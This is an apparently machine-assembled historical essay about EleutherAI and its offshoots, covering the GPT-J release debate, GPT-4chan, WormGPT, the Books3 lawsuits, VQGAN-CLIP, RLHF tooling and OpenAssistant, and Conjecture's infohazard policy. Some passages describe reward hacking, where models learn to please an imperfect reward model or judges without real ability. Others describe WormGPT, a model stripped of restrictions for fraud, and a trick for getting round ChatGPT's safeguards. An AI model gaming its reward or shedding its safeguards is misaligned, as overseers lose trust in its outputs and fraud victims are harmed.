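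Some alignment researchers were unconvinced. Leahy recalled in 2022 that people had asked him why he didn't just use GPT-2, which was already public, and had challenged him to name three experiments that needed a larger model. He replied that he could have named three but that this missed the point, because he had learned most of what he knew by building large models and staring at them very hard. That may be true, but it only supports training large models, since the members could have studied GPT-J without releasing it.

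A better objection is that research requires access for researchers, not for everyone. EleutherAI could have sent the weights to people who applied, much as OpenAI had done with a few institutions for GPT-2. It is fair to reply that a volunteer group with no payroll would have struggled to vet applicants, and that selection tends to favour people with well-known employers. Screening would therefore have been tedious and somewhat unfair, but the members never argued that it would have been worse than no screening.

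This premise has held up better than the others. Researchers did use the models, and Leahy later cited work on finding and editing facts inside GPT-J as one reason he thought the release had been worthwhile.

### Whom to trust about the risks

The essay's remarks on security theatre imply the premise about companies. EleutherAI's *Year One* (2021) states it directly, saying that for-profit firms have "explicit incentives to downplay risks and discourage security probing". Black and colleagues also objected on grounds of fairness, writing that people who oppose the release of language models rarely offer to stop using them and only want others to go without.

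The members were right about the incentive, but there are others. A company that sells access to a model can also profit from describing it as too dangerous to share, as many people suspected OpenAI of doing in 2019. Groups that release models have interests too, since EleutherAI's reputation and its deal with CoreWeave both depended on its releases.

More importantly, publishing one model does not let outsiders inspect another. Anyone could inspect GPT-J for hidden faults, but inspecting it revealed what OpenAI might be concealing about GPT-3 only to the extent that the two models were alike. The premise supports letting outsiders inspect companies' own models at least as well as it supports copying them.

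### No way back, and no clear place to stop

EleutherAI could have published a withheld model's weights at any time, but it could not have undone a release. This doesn't rule out publication, since waiting also means losing research. But a developer should want the benefits to exceed the harms by a comfortable margin, and should be more willing to wait the less it knows. The members did not discuss this difference between withholding and releasing in their essay.

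The members also did not return to Leahy's 2019 argument for a habit of caution. By that reasoning, releasing harmless models may create a habit of release that people carry over to harmful ones. The members said they would not publish "a truly unprecedentedly large model", and gave one quadrillion parameters as an example. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the essay offers no test for models between those sizes. Leahy later set a much lower limit, at models that were larger or more capable than anything else in existence. Black and colleagues also warned that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

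In 2022 Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, said that several open groups descended from EleutherAI, or distantly related to it, believed in releasing everything. He strongly disagreed with them and said that EleutherAI had never held that view, though it seemed to stand for it. It is hard to know how much EleutherAI's example influenced these groups, since many programmers favoured open source long before EleutherAI existed. Leahy also conceded that publishing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he did not think it was.

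According to Leahy, EleutherAI discovered at least two ways of getting better results from language models before anyone else and kept them private. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The group published that method later. Leahy did not name the other. The claim rests largely on his word, but it fits a group that was more selective about what it released than its reputation suggested.

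### GPT-4chan

The first well-known misuse of GPT-J came in 2022, about a year after its release. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, ran the Discord server where Purohit had first heard of EleutherAI. He fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist, antisemitic and misogynist abuse is routine. He then had bots post the model's output on the same board without saying they were bots.

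The bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days (The Gradient, 2022). About 15,000 came within 24 hours, which by Kilcher's count was more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. According to *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, users took a few days to distinguish the bots from federal agents, whom they always suspect of posting there. Kilcher then adjusted the bots and ran them on the board again.

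On 3 June Kilcher released a video about the project and put the fine-tuned model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The accompanying description included a strong warning against deploying it in the real world without strict limits, although he had already deployed it.

Hugging Face initially left the model up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that Kilcher had clearly warned of the problems and that the company had switched off the feature for trying the model on the page, according to the AI Incident Database. Delangue also thought the field could learn from a model trained on such data. Within days, the company hurriedly built a way to restrict who could download a model, then disabled access altogether. According to Fortune (2022), Delangue told users that the posting experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate" and that the company would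 probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. An employee acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face beforehand, when the restriction feature was not ready, and that the company should perhaps have asked him to wait.

By the time access ended, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face could remove the model from its own site but could do nothing about the copies.

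Critics objected to the experiment as well as the model. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher, said no research ethics board would have approved the experiment because the 4chan users had not consented to take part, according to The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale*. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford wrote a public condemnation, which hundreds of researchers and developers signed. According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*, the statement called for censure of Kilcher's actions, and its signatories came from universities and from companies including DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

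Kilcher called the project a prank and asked for a concrete instance of harm that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple script could not have caused. Nobody seems to have produced one. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, could only suggest in Fortune that it was "not impossible" the bots had pushed somebody over the edge. The clearest harm on record is indirect, the stream of transphobic abuse that Oakden-Rayner received after she spoke out. Kilcher condemned the abuse.

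The Gradient dismissed Kilcher's challenge as beside the point, comparing it to publishing a malware kit and announcing a few days later that nobody had yet been hurt. The comparison is fair when applied to his release of the model for download. Kilcher withheld the code for the bots, but he spared others the work of turning a general model into a hateful one. The Gradient agreed that researchers could use such a model to improve hate speech detection. Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for it, as he did with the logs of the bots' conversations.

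He also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, because it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, all these models did worse than random guessing, since they had learned the misconceptions from their training text. Fine-tuning on forum posts had probably made GPT-4chan forget some of them, which moved its answers closer to chance. The Gradient's author thought fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would raise the score even more.

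The episode counts against EleutherAI's view of who would do damage. Kilcher, working alone rather than for a government or company, produced a noticeable share of a large forum's traffic. OpenAI could have cut off his access to GPT-3, but EleutherAI couldn't do the same with GPT-J. Still, the damage seems to have been small, as EleutherAI predicted, and Kilcher had chosen a forum where vile posts were already common.

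Kilcher's defence also shows the problem with measuring each release against the one before. EleutherAI justified publishing a GPT-3-like model by pointing to GPT-3, and Kilcher justified GPT-4chan by pointing to GPT-J. Each step was small by that standard, but a long series of small steps can still lead to a dangerous release.

### WormGPT

In July 2023 SlashNext, an email-security company, described a chatbot called WormGPT that somebody was selling to criminals by subscription. The seller said it was based on GPT-J, had extra training on material about malware, and had none of the usual restrictions. SlashNext asked it for an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice and found the result disturbingly persuasive.

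The evidence linking WormGPT to GPT-J comes almost entirely from the seller. Nobody published WormGPT's weights or an independent analysis of them, and a man selling tools to fraudsters is not a fully reliable source. But he had little reason to lie about this, since a two-year-old model with six billion parameters would have done little to attract buyers by then. When the service closed in August, after heavy press coverage, the closing notice again named GPT-J. It added that customers could do as well or better with ChatGPT and a well-known trick for getting round its safeguards.

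There is even less evidence of harm. SlashNext's own test showed that the chatbot could write a convincing email, but the company reported no victims. Other sellers soon borrowed the name WormGPT. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products with that name and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Criminals were evidently willing to use both open and closed models.

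If the seller told the truth, WormGPT is what EleutherAI's critics had feared, a free model that a stranger turned into a product for fraud. But it is weak evidence that releasing the model made fraud worse.

### Books3, the subtitles and the courts

The best-documented complaints against EleutherAI concern the Pile. About 12% of its raw text was Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used takedown notices under American copyright law to get Books3 removed from the web, but copies of the original dataset kept circulating. By 2024 the Pile had disappeared from its original site, but anyone could still get it through file-sharing services.

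In July 2024 an investigation by Proof News and WIRED found that the Pile contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos on over 48,000 channels. The subtitles made up less than half a percent of the text. Apple, Anthropic, Nvidia and Salesforce had all used the Pile. YouTube said that scraping subtitles broke its terms of service. Nobody had asked the video makers for permission, and some of them called it theft.

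Journalists could search for particular books and videos because EleutherAI had published the dataset and described its contents. Authors who suspected that GPT-3 had been trained on their novels could not check in the same way. Openness made EleutherAI easier to hold to account than companies that may have used similar material, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to disclose their data.

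Most of the lawsuits that cite the Pile target companies that trained on it, but one also named EleutherAI. In October 2023, a group of authors including Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg over Books3, but later dropped EleutherAI from the case.

In June 2025, judges in two such cases ruled that the companies' training on books was fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. The first case was against Meta, which had used Books3 for its first Llama model. The judge stressed that the authors had offered little evidence of damage to the market for their books, and that other authors might do better. In the second case, which three authors had brought against Anthropic in August 2024, the judge ruled that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to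 pay $1.5 billion, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

That settlement covers books from two other pirate libraries but not Books3, because the judge had declined to let the Books3 claims proceed as a class action. A separate suit against Nvidia over the Pile, filed in March 2024, was still open in early 2026. None of the rulings decided whether EleutherAI broke the law by publishing the collection. But the judge in the Anthropic case treated how copies were obtained separately from how they were later used, which is a difficulty for Books3 because its copies came from a pirate library.

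### The Common Pile

EleutherAI responded in June 2025 by releasing a new dataset, the Common Pile. Its partners included Hugging Face, the AI company Poolside and the US Library of Congress, and more than two dozen researchers at 14 institutions took part. The dataset holds about 8 terabytes of text, roughly nine times as much as the Pile. It includes only works that are in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, including commercial ones.

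The hard part was establishing which licences were valid. People often upload other people's work under an open licence they have no right to grant, which the researchers call licence laundering. The researchers therefore left out some popular datasets whose licences they could not trace to the original owners. A Creative Commons notice on a web page may apply only to a photograph, so for the web portion they checked the largest sites by hand and kept those where the licence covered the text. Software could do only part of this work, and it took a long time. Many open licences also require credit to the author, and it remains unclear what that means for a model that blends millions of texts.

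To test the data, the researchers trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. By the same rule of thumb as for GPT-J, the total numbers of operations are

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²²

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

The smaller run used less computing than GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2 models are close comparisons because they were trained on about one and two trillion tokens respectively. The researchers found that Comma performed about as well as these and other models trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. It was stronger on tests of knowledge and code, but weaker on some tests of everyday common sense, including HellaSwag, on which GPT-NeoX-20B had also done badly.

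A developer with this much computing power apparently loses little by respecting copyright. But Llama 2 was two years old when the Common Pile appeared, and both Comma models were far behind the best models of 2025. Some of those models were trained on more than ten times as much text, and nobody has shown that this much openly licensed text exists.

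## Spin-off groups in images, biology and human-feedback training, 2021–2026

In the spring of 2021, EleutherAI's language-model team was waiting for graphics chips. Meanwhile, other people on the same server were making pictures, and a third group was trying to copy a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The protein group moved to its own server within months. Most of the image researchers later joined Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. A project on training language models with human preferences became a lab called CarperAI, whose founder then started a company with money from Microsoft's venture fund.

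Money was a major reason people left EleutherAI. In its history of 2021 and 2022, the group admitted that it was teaching volunteers skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free.

### Steering an image generator with CLIP

OpenAI had announced DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter network that turned text into pictures, but outsiders could not use it, and training something similar cost far more than volunteers could pay. Katherine Crowson, a member of EleutherAI, thought of a way to get pictures from text without training anything, by connecting two networks that other people had already trained and published. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

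OpenAI's CLIP converts a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers. The lists for a picture and a fitting caption are similar, so CLIP can measure how well the two match, but it cannot generate pictures. VQGAN turns a compact numerical code into a picture but does not process text.

The program begins with a random code, from which VQGAN produces a meaningless picture. It makes many altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping, tilting and recolouring it, and uses CLIP to measure how far each copy is from the prompt. It then calculates how a small change to each number in the code would affect the average distance, and adjusts the code slightly to reduce that distance. It draws the picture again and repeats the process, 400 times in the paper's experiments. Unlike in ordinary training, the weights of both networks stay fixed and only the picture's code changes. To edit a photograph,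 the user starts from the photograph instead of a random code.

The quantity that the program tries to reduce is

Loss = L_CLIP + α × (1/N) × Σ Z_i²

L_CLIP is the average distance between the altered copies and the prompt. It averages over altered copies because CLIP's measurement of a single picture is too erratic to follow. The Z_i are the N numbers in the code, and α sets the weight of the second term, which pushes numbers that contribute little towards zero. Without that term, the pictures tended to contain patches of unwanted texture.

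Users soon learned to exploit CLIP's training. Many high-quality images on the internet have captions that mention Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. According to EleutherAI, members found that adding "unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures much better.

To test VQGAN-CLIP, Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures from it and other models matched twelve prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. A small public version of OpenAI's GLIDE averaged 3.3 with CLIP and 2.3 without it, and minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, averaged 2.7. The researchers gave the other models an advantage by using the best of five pictures from each, but only the first from their own. But they chose the prompts themselves and told the raters to put a good match above a good-looking picture.

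A bigger problem is that the test left out the full DALL-E and GLIDE, because their developers had refused the researchers access. The paper nevertheless concludes that the method outperforms "prior approaches like DALL-E". EleutherAI is more candid in its written history, which describes its models as clearly worse than the original DALL-E, though vastly cheaper to make.

### Who paid for the pictures

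The method needed less than 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, so anybody with a Google account could run it on a free online notebook. It was slow, however. On an Nvidia V100, a powerful chip of the time, one picture took 188.3 seconds, against 16.3 for minDALL-E. But minDALL-E had first needed 792 hours of training on such chips. The number of pictures n at which the two cost the same is given by

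188.3 × n = 792 × 3600 + 16.3 × n

n ≈ 16,600

Crowson and colleagues put the break-even point at about 15,800 images. The same calculation gives about 387,000 for the small GLIDE model, which took roughly 19,200 hours to train. A researcher who wants to try an idea will not generate that many, so the method took less computing time for that purpose.

VQGAN-CLIP did not save computing time for the public as a whole. By early 2022 commercial websites had used it over 10 million times. At 172 extra seconds per use, that would total nearly 480,000 hours on a V100, about 600 times what it took to train minDALL-E. This is only a rough estimate, because the sites may have used other chips and settings. The saving came from avoiding a large payment at the start. Users and small firms paid a little each time instead, and nobody had to persuade an investor first.

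The code had been public since April 2021, a year before the paper. More than a dozen commercial apps, including NightCafe and Wombo, sold access to it, and artists sold over 500 pictures made with it as NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership. On EleutherAI's own server, a bot running on donated GPUs had made over 35,000 pictures by July 2021. Other researchers replaced the text prompts with sound, or used the method to design materials.

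Ryan Murdock, an artist and programmer, had combined the same two networks at about the same time but did not release his version. Crowson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that he declined an invitation to be a co-author. EleutherAI's version differed in that anyone could use and improve it.

### A restriction that lasted six days

On 19 July 2021 OpenAI released several diffusion models, which make a picture by starting with noise and removing it in steps. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI justified the release in its documentation by saying that the models could produce only the kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On 25 July an EleutherAI member known as RiversHaveWings got them to produce pictures from arbitrary text by using CLIP to steer each step.

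The episode was small and produced mostly art, but it exposes a weakness in how developers decide whether a model is safe to publish. OpenAI's assessment may have been correct for the models on their own, but it missed what they could do when combined with CLIP. OpenAI had published CLIP too, and volunteers had already been using it to steer another image generator since the spring. A developer who publishes weights has to consider every other public model that somebody might connect to them, including models that do not exist yet.

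In early 2022, Crowson and other members trained their own image models, at a time when a new method could be out of date within a week. Stability AI then hired most of the people on the server who had experience with such models. It let them publish their work, and Crowson continued to collaborate with EleutherAI. She and Stability also trained a model for enlarging pictures, which EleutherAI lists in its library. Even so, research on generating images from text gradually moved off the server.

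LAION, a volunteer group that collected image datasets, developed alongside EleutherAI, which described it as a similar organisation and did not claim it as an offshoot. According to EleutherAI, LAION had by early 2023 published two enormous datasets and supported DALL-E Mini, a popular open image generator. The two groups' work was complementary. CLIP and its successors learn from captioned pictures, so open image models need open collections of them, much as GPT-Neo had needed the Pile.

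### Biology and medicine

The biology group began on 2 January 2021, the day EleutherAI announced its deal with CoreWeave. Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide started to replicate AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Their channel attracted biologists and chemists as well as programmers, and the group moved to its own server before finishing the replication.

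That server became OpenBioML, a meeting place for people from biology and open AI research. According to EleutherAI's announcement on LessWrong, OpenBioML later worked with researchers at Harvard and Columbia on a paper about how AlphaFold2 learns. The paper is apparently *OpenFold*, for which the researchers retrained AlphaFold2 from scratch. EleutherAI calls its own part minor. It contributed computing power, some knowledge of large computer systems and help with interpretability. It took the paper as evidence that funding fairly small training runs can be worthwhile.

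Unlike the image researchers, who were hired away, the biologists left because their subject needed its own specialists and discussions. MedARC, which Tanishq Abraham founded after leaving EleutherAI, also focused on one field, the use of large language models and other new AI methods in medicine.

### How human feedback trains a model

CarperAI's field was closer to alignment. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to do what somebody asks. Given a question, a pretrained model might well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known remedy. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) summarises the three-step procedure that OpenAI's researchers published in 2022.

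1. People write examples of good answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them.
2. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train another network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

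In the common version of step 2, the scores r of two answers A and B are supposed to predict how likely a person is to prefer A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula gives an 88% chance that A is ranked above B. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the rankings as well as possible.

The reward model is necessary because people could never read all the answers in step 3. It is also the weak point, because the language model learns to get high scores from an imperfect imitation of the raters, who are imperfect themselves. If the raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will encourage confident wrong answers.

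RLHF nevertheless worked well. OpenAI reported that people preferred the output of a model trained with it to that of a model 100 times larger trained without it. Groups without OpenAI's budget therefore had an obvious interest in the method.

### CarperAI and trlX

Louis Castricato, who had worked out the image-editing part of VQGAN-CLIP, finished a preference-learning project at EleutherAI in late 2021. He noticed that nobody in open research was trying to build a counterpart to InstructGPT, the model OpenAI had trained with human feedback. In spring 2022 he set up CarperAI to build one. Within about eight months the lab had 13 full-time staff and over 40 volunteers.

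CarperAI's main product was trlX, a free software library for step 3, reinforcement learning. The library's documentation, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, includes an example that trains GPT-2 in a single line of code, with a reward equal to the number of times "cats" appears in the output. Another example gives GPT-J two samples, "dolphins" with a reward of 1 and "geese" with a reward of 100. (The goose was EleutherAI's mascot.) For serious work, the user would replace the word count with a reward model, which could be trained with autocrit, a separate CarperAI library.

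A model that wrote "cats" over and over would get an excellent score, which is the problem of Leahy's coffee-fetching robot again.

With trlX, users could train models of up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-NeoX-20B, on the standard set-up, and larger ones with software from Nvidia. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) report in *trlX* that it can train models of 70 billion parameters and more. Because PPO is hard to implement for large models, they also offered implicit language Q-learning, which needs less computation. PPO requires the model to keep generating new answers during training, while implicit language Q-learning uses a fixed collection of text that has already been scored. They found its results competitive. On two well-known tasks with public preference data, people preferred the trained models over the untrained ones about as strongly as in the original research.

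This suggests that outsiders could get similar results with a free tool, but it does not show that they could build another InstructGPT. Other researchers had already collected the human judgements for the two tasks, and a general assistant needs many more, covering every subject people ask about.

To fill that gap, CarperAI announced a week after releasing trlX that it would work with partners to train and publish a large instruction-following model. Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect the human feedback, EleutherAI and a start-up called Multi would do the pretraining, and Hugging Face would host the model. CarperAI called this the first attempt at an open model trained with RLHF, and said the method "dramatically reduces" risks such as misinformation and social bias. About six months later, Kilcher and colleagues wrote more cautiously that RLHF can lessen some of these faults and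 make others worse.

EleutherAI's history, which covers CarperAI's first eight months, credits the lab with two libraries, trlX and OpenELM, but doesn't mention a flagship model. CarperAI did publish smaller models, including some for writing code. Its Hugging Face page lists 14 models, last updated in December 2024, and three demonstrations, none of which was running (its chatbot StableVicuna was "paused"). trlX outlasted the plan for a flagship model, perhaps because a small team can write software without first organising thousands of people to judge answers.

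### OpenAssistant

LAION and Yannic Kilcher, who had made GPT-4chan the year before, set out to recruit thousands of volunteers for a project called OpenAssistant. Volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an AI assistant, and rated one another's replies. According to Kilcher and colleagues, over 13,500 people took part. The resulting dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, all but 8,576 of them written by humans, and 461,292 quality ratings.

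Connor Leahy had come to believe that people will rarely do boring work unless you pay them. OpenAssistant partly avoided this problem by splitting the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply to another, rate a message or rank several replies, then leave without holding up the rest. People earned points and places on leaderboards, and lost points if others voted their answers down. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints against them.

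Writing prompts was so popular with the volunteers that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got beyond the opening prompt, and only 10,968, about one in six, were complete. Writing a good reply took much longer and often required some research, although many volunteers said they enjoyed it most.

The organisers used the data to fine-tune three families of open-weight models: Falcon, EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's LLaMA. The first column of results in the table is the average score on standard language tests, run with EleutherAI's testing software. The Vicuna rating comes from head-to-head comparisons between chatbots. OpenAI Evals is a mixed set of tasks, and HumanEval is a programming test. Higher scores are better in every column.

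| Model | Standard tests | Vicuna rating | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 12B, original | 60.33 | – | – | – |
| Pythia 12B, fine-tuned | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 40B, original | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, fine-tuned on top-ranked replies | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, fine-tuned on mixed data | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
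| LLaMA 65B, original | 67.24 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA 30B, fine-tuned | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, fine-tuned, then RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Kilcher and colleagues' Falcon and LLaMA models beat the originals, but their fine-tuned Pythia scored very slightly lower than the original, although they say that their models consistently did better. One Falcon model had a higher Vicuna rating than ChatGPT but got 9% on the programming test, where ChatGPT got 72%. The volunteers had apparently taught it to answer in a way that judges liked, without giving it abilities that the underlying model lacked.

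RLHF helped OpenAssistant's models less than it had helped OpenAI's. It raised LLaMA's Vicuna rating by 89 points but lowered its programming score. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the weaker results came from training the reward model on volunteers' rankings of one another's answers, which the project needed anyway for quality control. OpenAI's raters had ranked answers written by the model. OpenAssistant's reward model therefore learned to tell good human answers from bad ones but was then used to score a model's answers, which go wrong in different ways. This explanation is plausible, but the group had not yet tested it.

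The models may also have learned the preferences of a narrow group. Of the 270 people who answered a survey on the project's Discord channel, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. A few enthusiasts did much of the work. English was the most common language. Spanish came second, largely because Carlos Santana, a Spanish-speaking YouTuber, had promoted the project. A company's paid raters may be no more representative, but OpenAssistant published its data, its instructions to raters and these figures, so critics could see the problem. The organisers recommended the models for academic research only.

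The project shows that volunteers can supply human feedback in bulk, though they needed some help from institutions. Redmond AI provided computing power for training, Stability AI and Hugging Face provided it for running the models, and LAION gave legal advice and served as the website's official contact.

### Stability AI as patron

Stability supported open research by employing the image researchers, providing computing power for OpenAssistant, and backing EleutherAI's recovery and reorganisation as a non-profit.

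Sources disagree on whether CarperAI belonged to EleutherAI or Stability. CarperAI described itself as a lab within EleutherAI, its parent organisation, and TechTarget repeated this, adding that Stability supported EleutherAI. But Humanloop, one of the partners in the planned model, called CarperAI a subsidiary of Stability. EleutherAI was not yet a legal entity in 2022 and could hardly have employed 13 people, so Humanloop's description is probably closer to how CarperAI was funded.

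In return, Stability got experienced staff and a good deal of credit. Humanloop announced the planned model as a partnership with Stability, not with EleutherAI. Castricato later became Stability's head of language models and was responsible for releasing Stable Beluga 2, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. People who had developed their skills as volunteers working in public were now producing models under Stability's brand, though anyone could still download the weights.

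Stability's patronage had mixed effects on EleutherAI itself. After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, the server went so quiet that members wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Former leaders had taken jobs elsewhere or, like Leahy, founded a company, and those who remained were mostly busy with projects run by other organisations. People wanted to be where the work was, so each departure encouraged more. Stability had contributed to the decline by hiring the image researchers, and its support helped to reverse it later in the year, but EleutherAI had no income of its own and little control over either.

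### SynthLabs and Overworld

In February 2024 Castricato launched SynthLabs with Nathan Lile, formerly chief of staff at Stability, and Francis deSouza, a former chief executive of the biotechnology company Illumina. SynthLabs had begun as a project inside EleutherAI, and Biderman, by then EleutherAI's executive director, became an adviser. *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* (Metz, 2024) reports that the money came from Microsoft's fund M12 and from First Spark Ventures, the fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. SynthLabs would not say how much it had raised.

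SynthLabs planned to sell software, some of it open source, that helps companies test and adjust language models. Its investors hoped to replace much of the human feedback in RLHF with feedback from other AI models. Stewart and Dixit (2024), in *Why We Invested In Synth Labs*, argue that human raters make mistakes and sometimes act in bad faith, that collecting their judgements takes weeks or months, and that companies don't want strangers reading confidential data. OpenAssistant had already run into the first two of these problems. But a model that learns from another model's judgements can also pick up that model's errors, possibly without any human noticing.

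In an early paper, Castricato, Lile and Biderman used GPT-4 and Stable Beluga 2 to generate conversations, then trained a chatbot on them to avoid one subject and talk about another. Lile told Metz that the tools would let customers decide "what alignment means for your business or your personal preferences". This is alignment in the sense of doing what the user intends, and companies will pay for it. EleutherAI's founders had worried about a quite different question, whether anyone could control a system much more capable than its users.

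Lile still described SynthLabs as a research lab first. In an interview published in December 2024 in M12's *Founders Feature* (McNulty, 2024), he said that it worked closely with EleutherAI and wanted to become the leading open-science lab for post-training, the stages after pretraining. He thought that a handful of large companies held too much of this expertise. M12 is an investor, so its website was unlikely to publish doubts about the plan, but the aim was much the same as CarperAI's had been.

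Castricato has since moved to a different field. In 2025 he started Overworld, a Rhode Island company building video game worlds that change as a character moves through them (Fortune, 2026). The company, originally called Wayfarer Labs, raised $4.5 million in its first funding round, led by Kindred Ventures (Pulse 2.0's *Overworld*). In January 2026 it released an experimental model that generates such worlds entirely on the player's machine (Overworld, 2026).

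## Conjecture, the alignment company of EleutherAI's founders, 2022–2026

Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of EleutherAI's three founders, left to study whether anyone could control an AI system much more capable than its users. With Gabriel Alfour they founded Conjecture, a London company whose early staff came mostly from EleutherAI. The company announced itself on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) recalls a chaotic group of seven in a tiny coworking space with too little oxygen. The company lasted about four years.

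### Why the founders wanted a business

EleutherAI's volunteers tended to drift away before finishing difficult projects. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a third party's digest of his essays and interviews, reports that Leahy later gave this as one reason for founding Conjecture. A company could pay people to work on one problem for years.

A charity funded by grants could have done that too, but the founders preferred a for-profit company because they thought investment would let them grow faster while leaving them free to do alignment research. They also reasoned that appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported their aims. The three founders kept control of the company.

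The first backers included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, the investor Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November, also invested. By mid-2023 Conjecture had raised $10 million from venture capitalists.

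The founders had not decided what to sell. In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, they suggested API access to useful models, interpretability tools, or a complete online software service. They did not intend to make the most capable models more capable, and thought they could turn a profit without doing so.

The commercial side was the weakest part of Conjecture's plan. In April 2022 a small firm's language product could still impress people, but ChatGPT appeared less than eight months later, and customers could then compare Conjecture's products with those of far richer companies. The investors presumably hoped for a return, and the most obvious way to earn one in AI was to build more powerful systems, which the founders had ruled out.

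### Secret, private and public

Conjecture's default was not to disclose its research. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out the rules, which it made public on 29 July after comments from outside researchers, among them Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and EleutherAI's third founder, Leo Gao. The infohazards it had in mind were findings that could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The procedure was roughly this:

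1. The company labels each project secret, private or public.
2. Staff discuss a secret project only with selected individuals, and a private one only with selected groups. They may discuss a public project with anyone, but should still use discretion.
3. Anyone in doubt asks the project's leader or the company's infohazard coordinator.
4. Before staff publish a finding, reviewers consider whether it could help people who are trying to build more capable models. If it passes, it usually goes on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

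Keeping the first group small makes sense because secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. Suppose each of n people keeps a secret with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is

pⁿ

At p = 0.98, that gives 82% for ten people but only 55% for thirty.

One reader of the policy objected that it described a process but, apart from listing five kinds of presumed hazard, gave little help in deciding which ideas were dangerous. The project leaders and the coordinator made those decisions. The complaint is fair, since outsiders could see how Conjecture made a decision but could not check whether it was a good one. Between organisations, the system relied mostly on reputation, because alignment was a small field and nobody would confide again in a person who had leaked a secret.

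Although EleutherAI was an open collective, it had never published everything, so its founders' rules for Conjecture were not a complete break from its practice. The rules also fit its members' argument for copying GPT-3, which was that OpenAI had done most of the damage by revealing that such a model was possible. If that is right, a group that expects to discover something new should be far more careful than one that copies something old, and even the news that a method works may be worth hiding.

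Other organisations had similar rules. Anthropic decided case by case and formally reviewed difficult cases, though it published less of its procedure than Conjecture did. *Orthogonal*, the announcement of a small alignment group, calls Conjecture's document "a sensible precedent".

### The argument over publishing interpretability

One worry about interpretability research is that engineers who understand why a design works can improve it. The research can look like the safest subject in AI because it describes models that already exist.

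In one example from late 2022, a finding about how language models work led fairly directly to a more capable design. Anthropic's researchers had found "induction heads", parts of a model that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Researchers at Stanford used a test based on this behaviour to find out why an alternative type of network, which handles long texts with less computation, was worse at language. They then designed a new version, H3, to correct the weakness.

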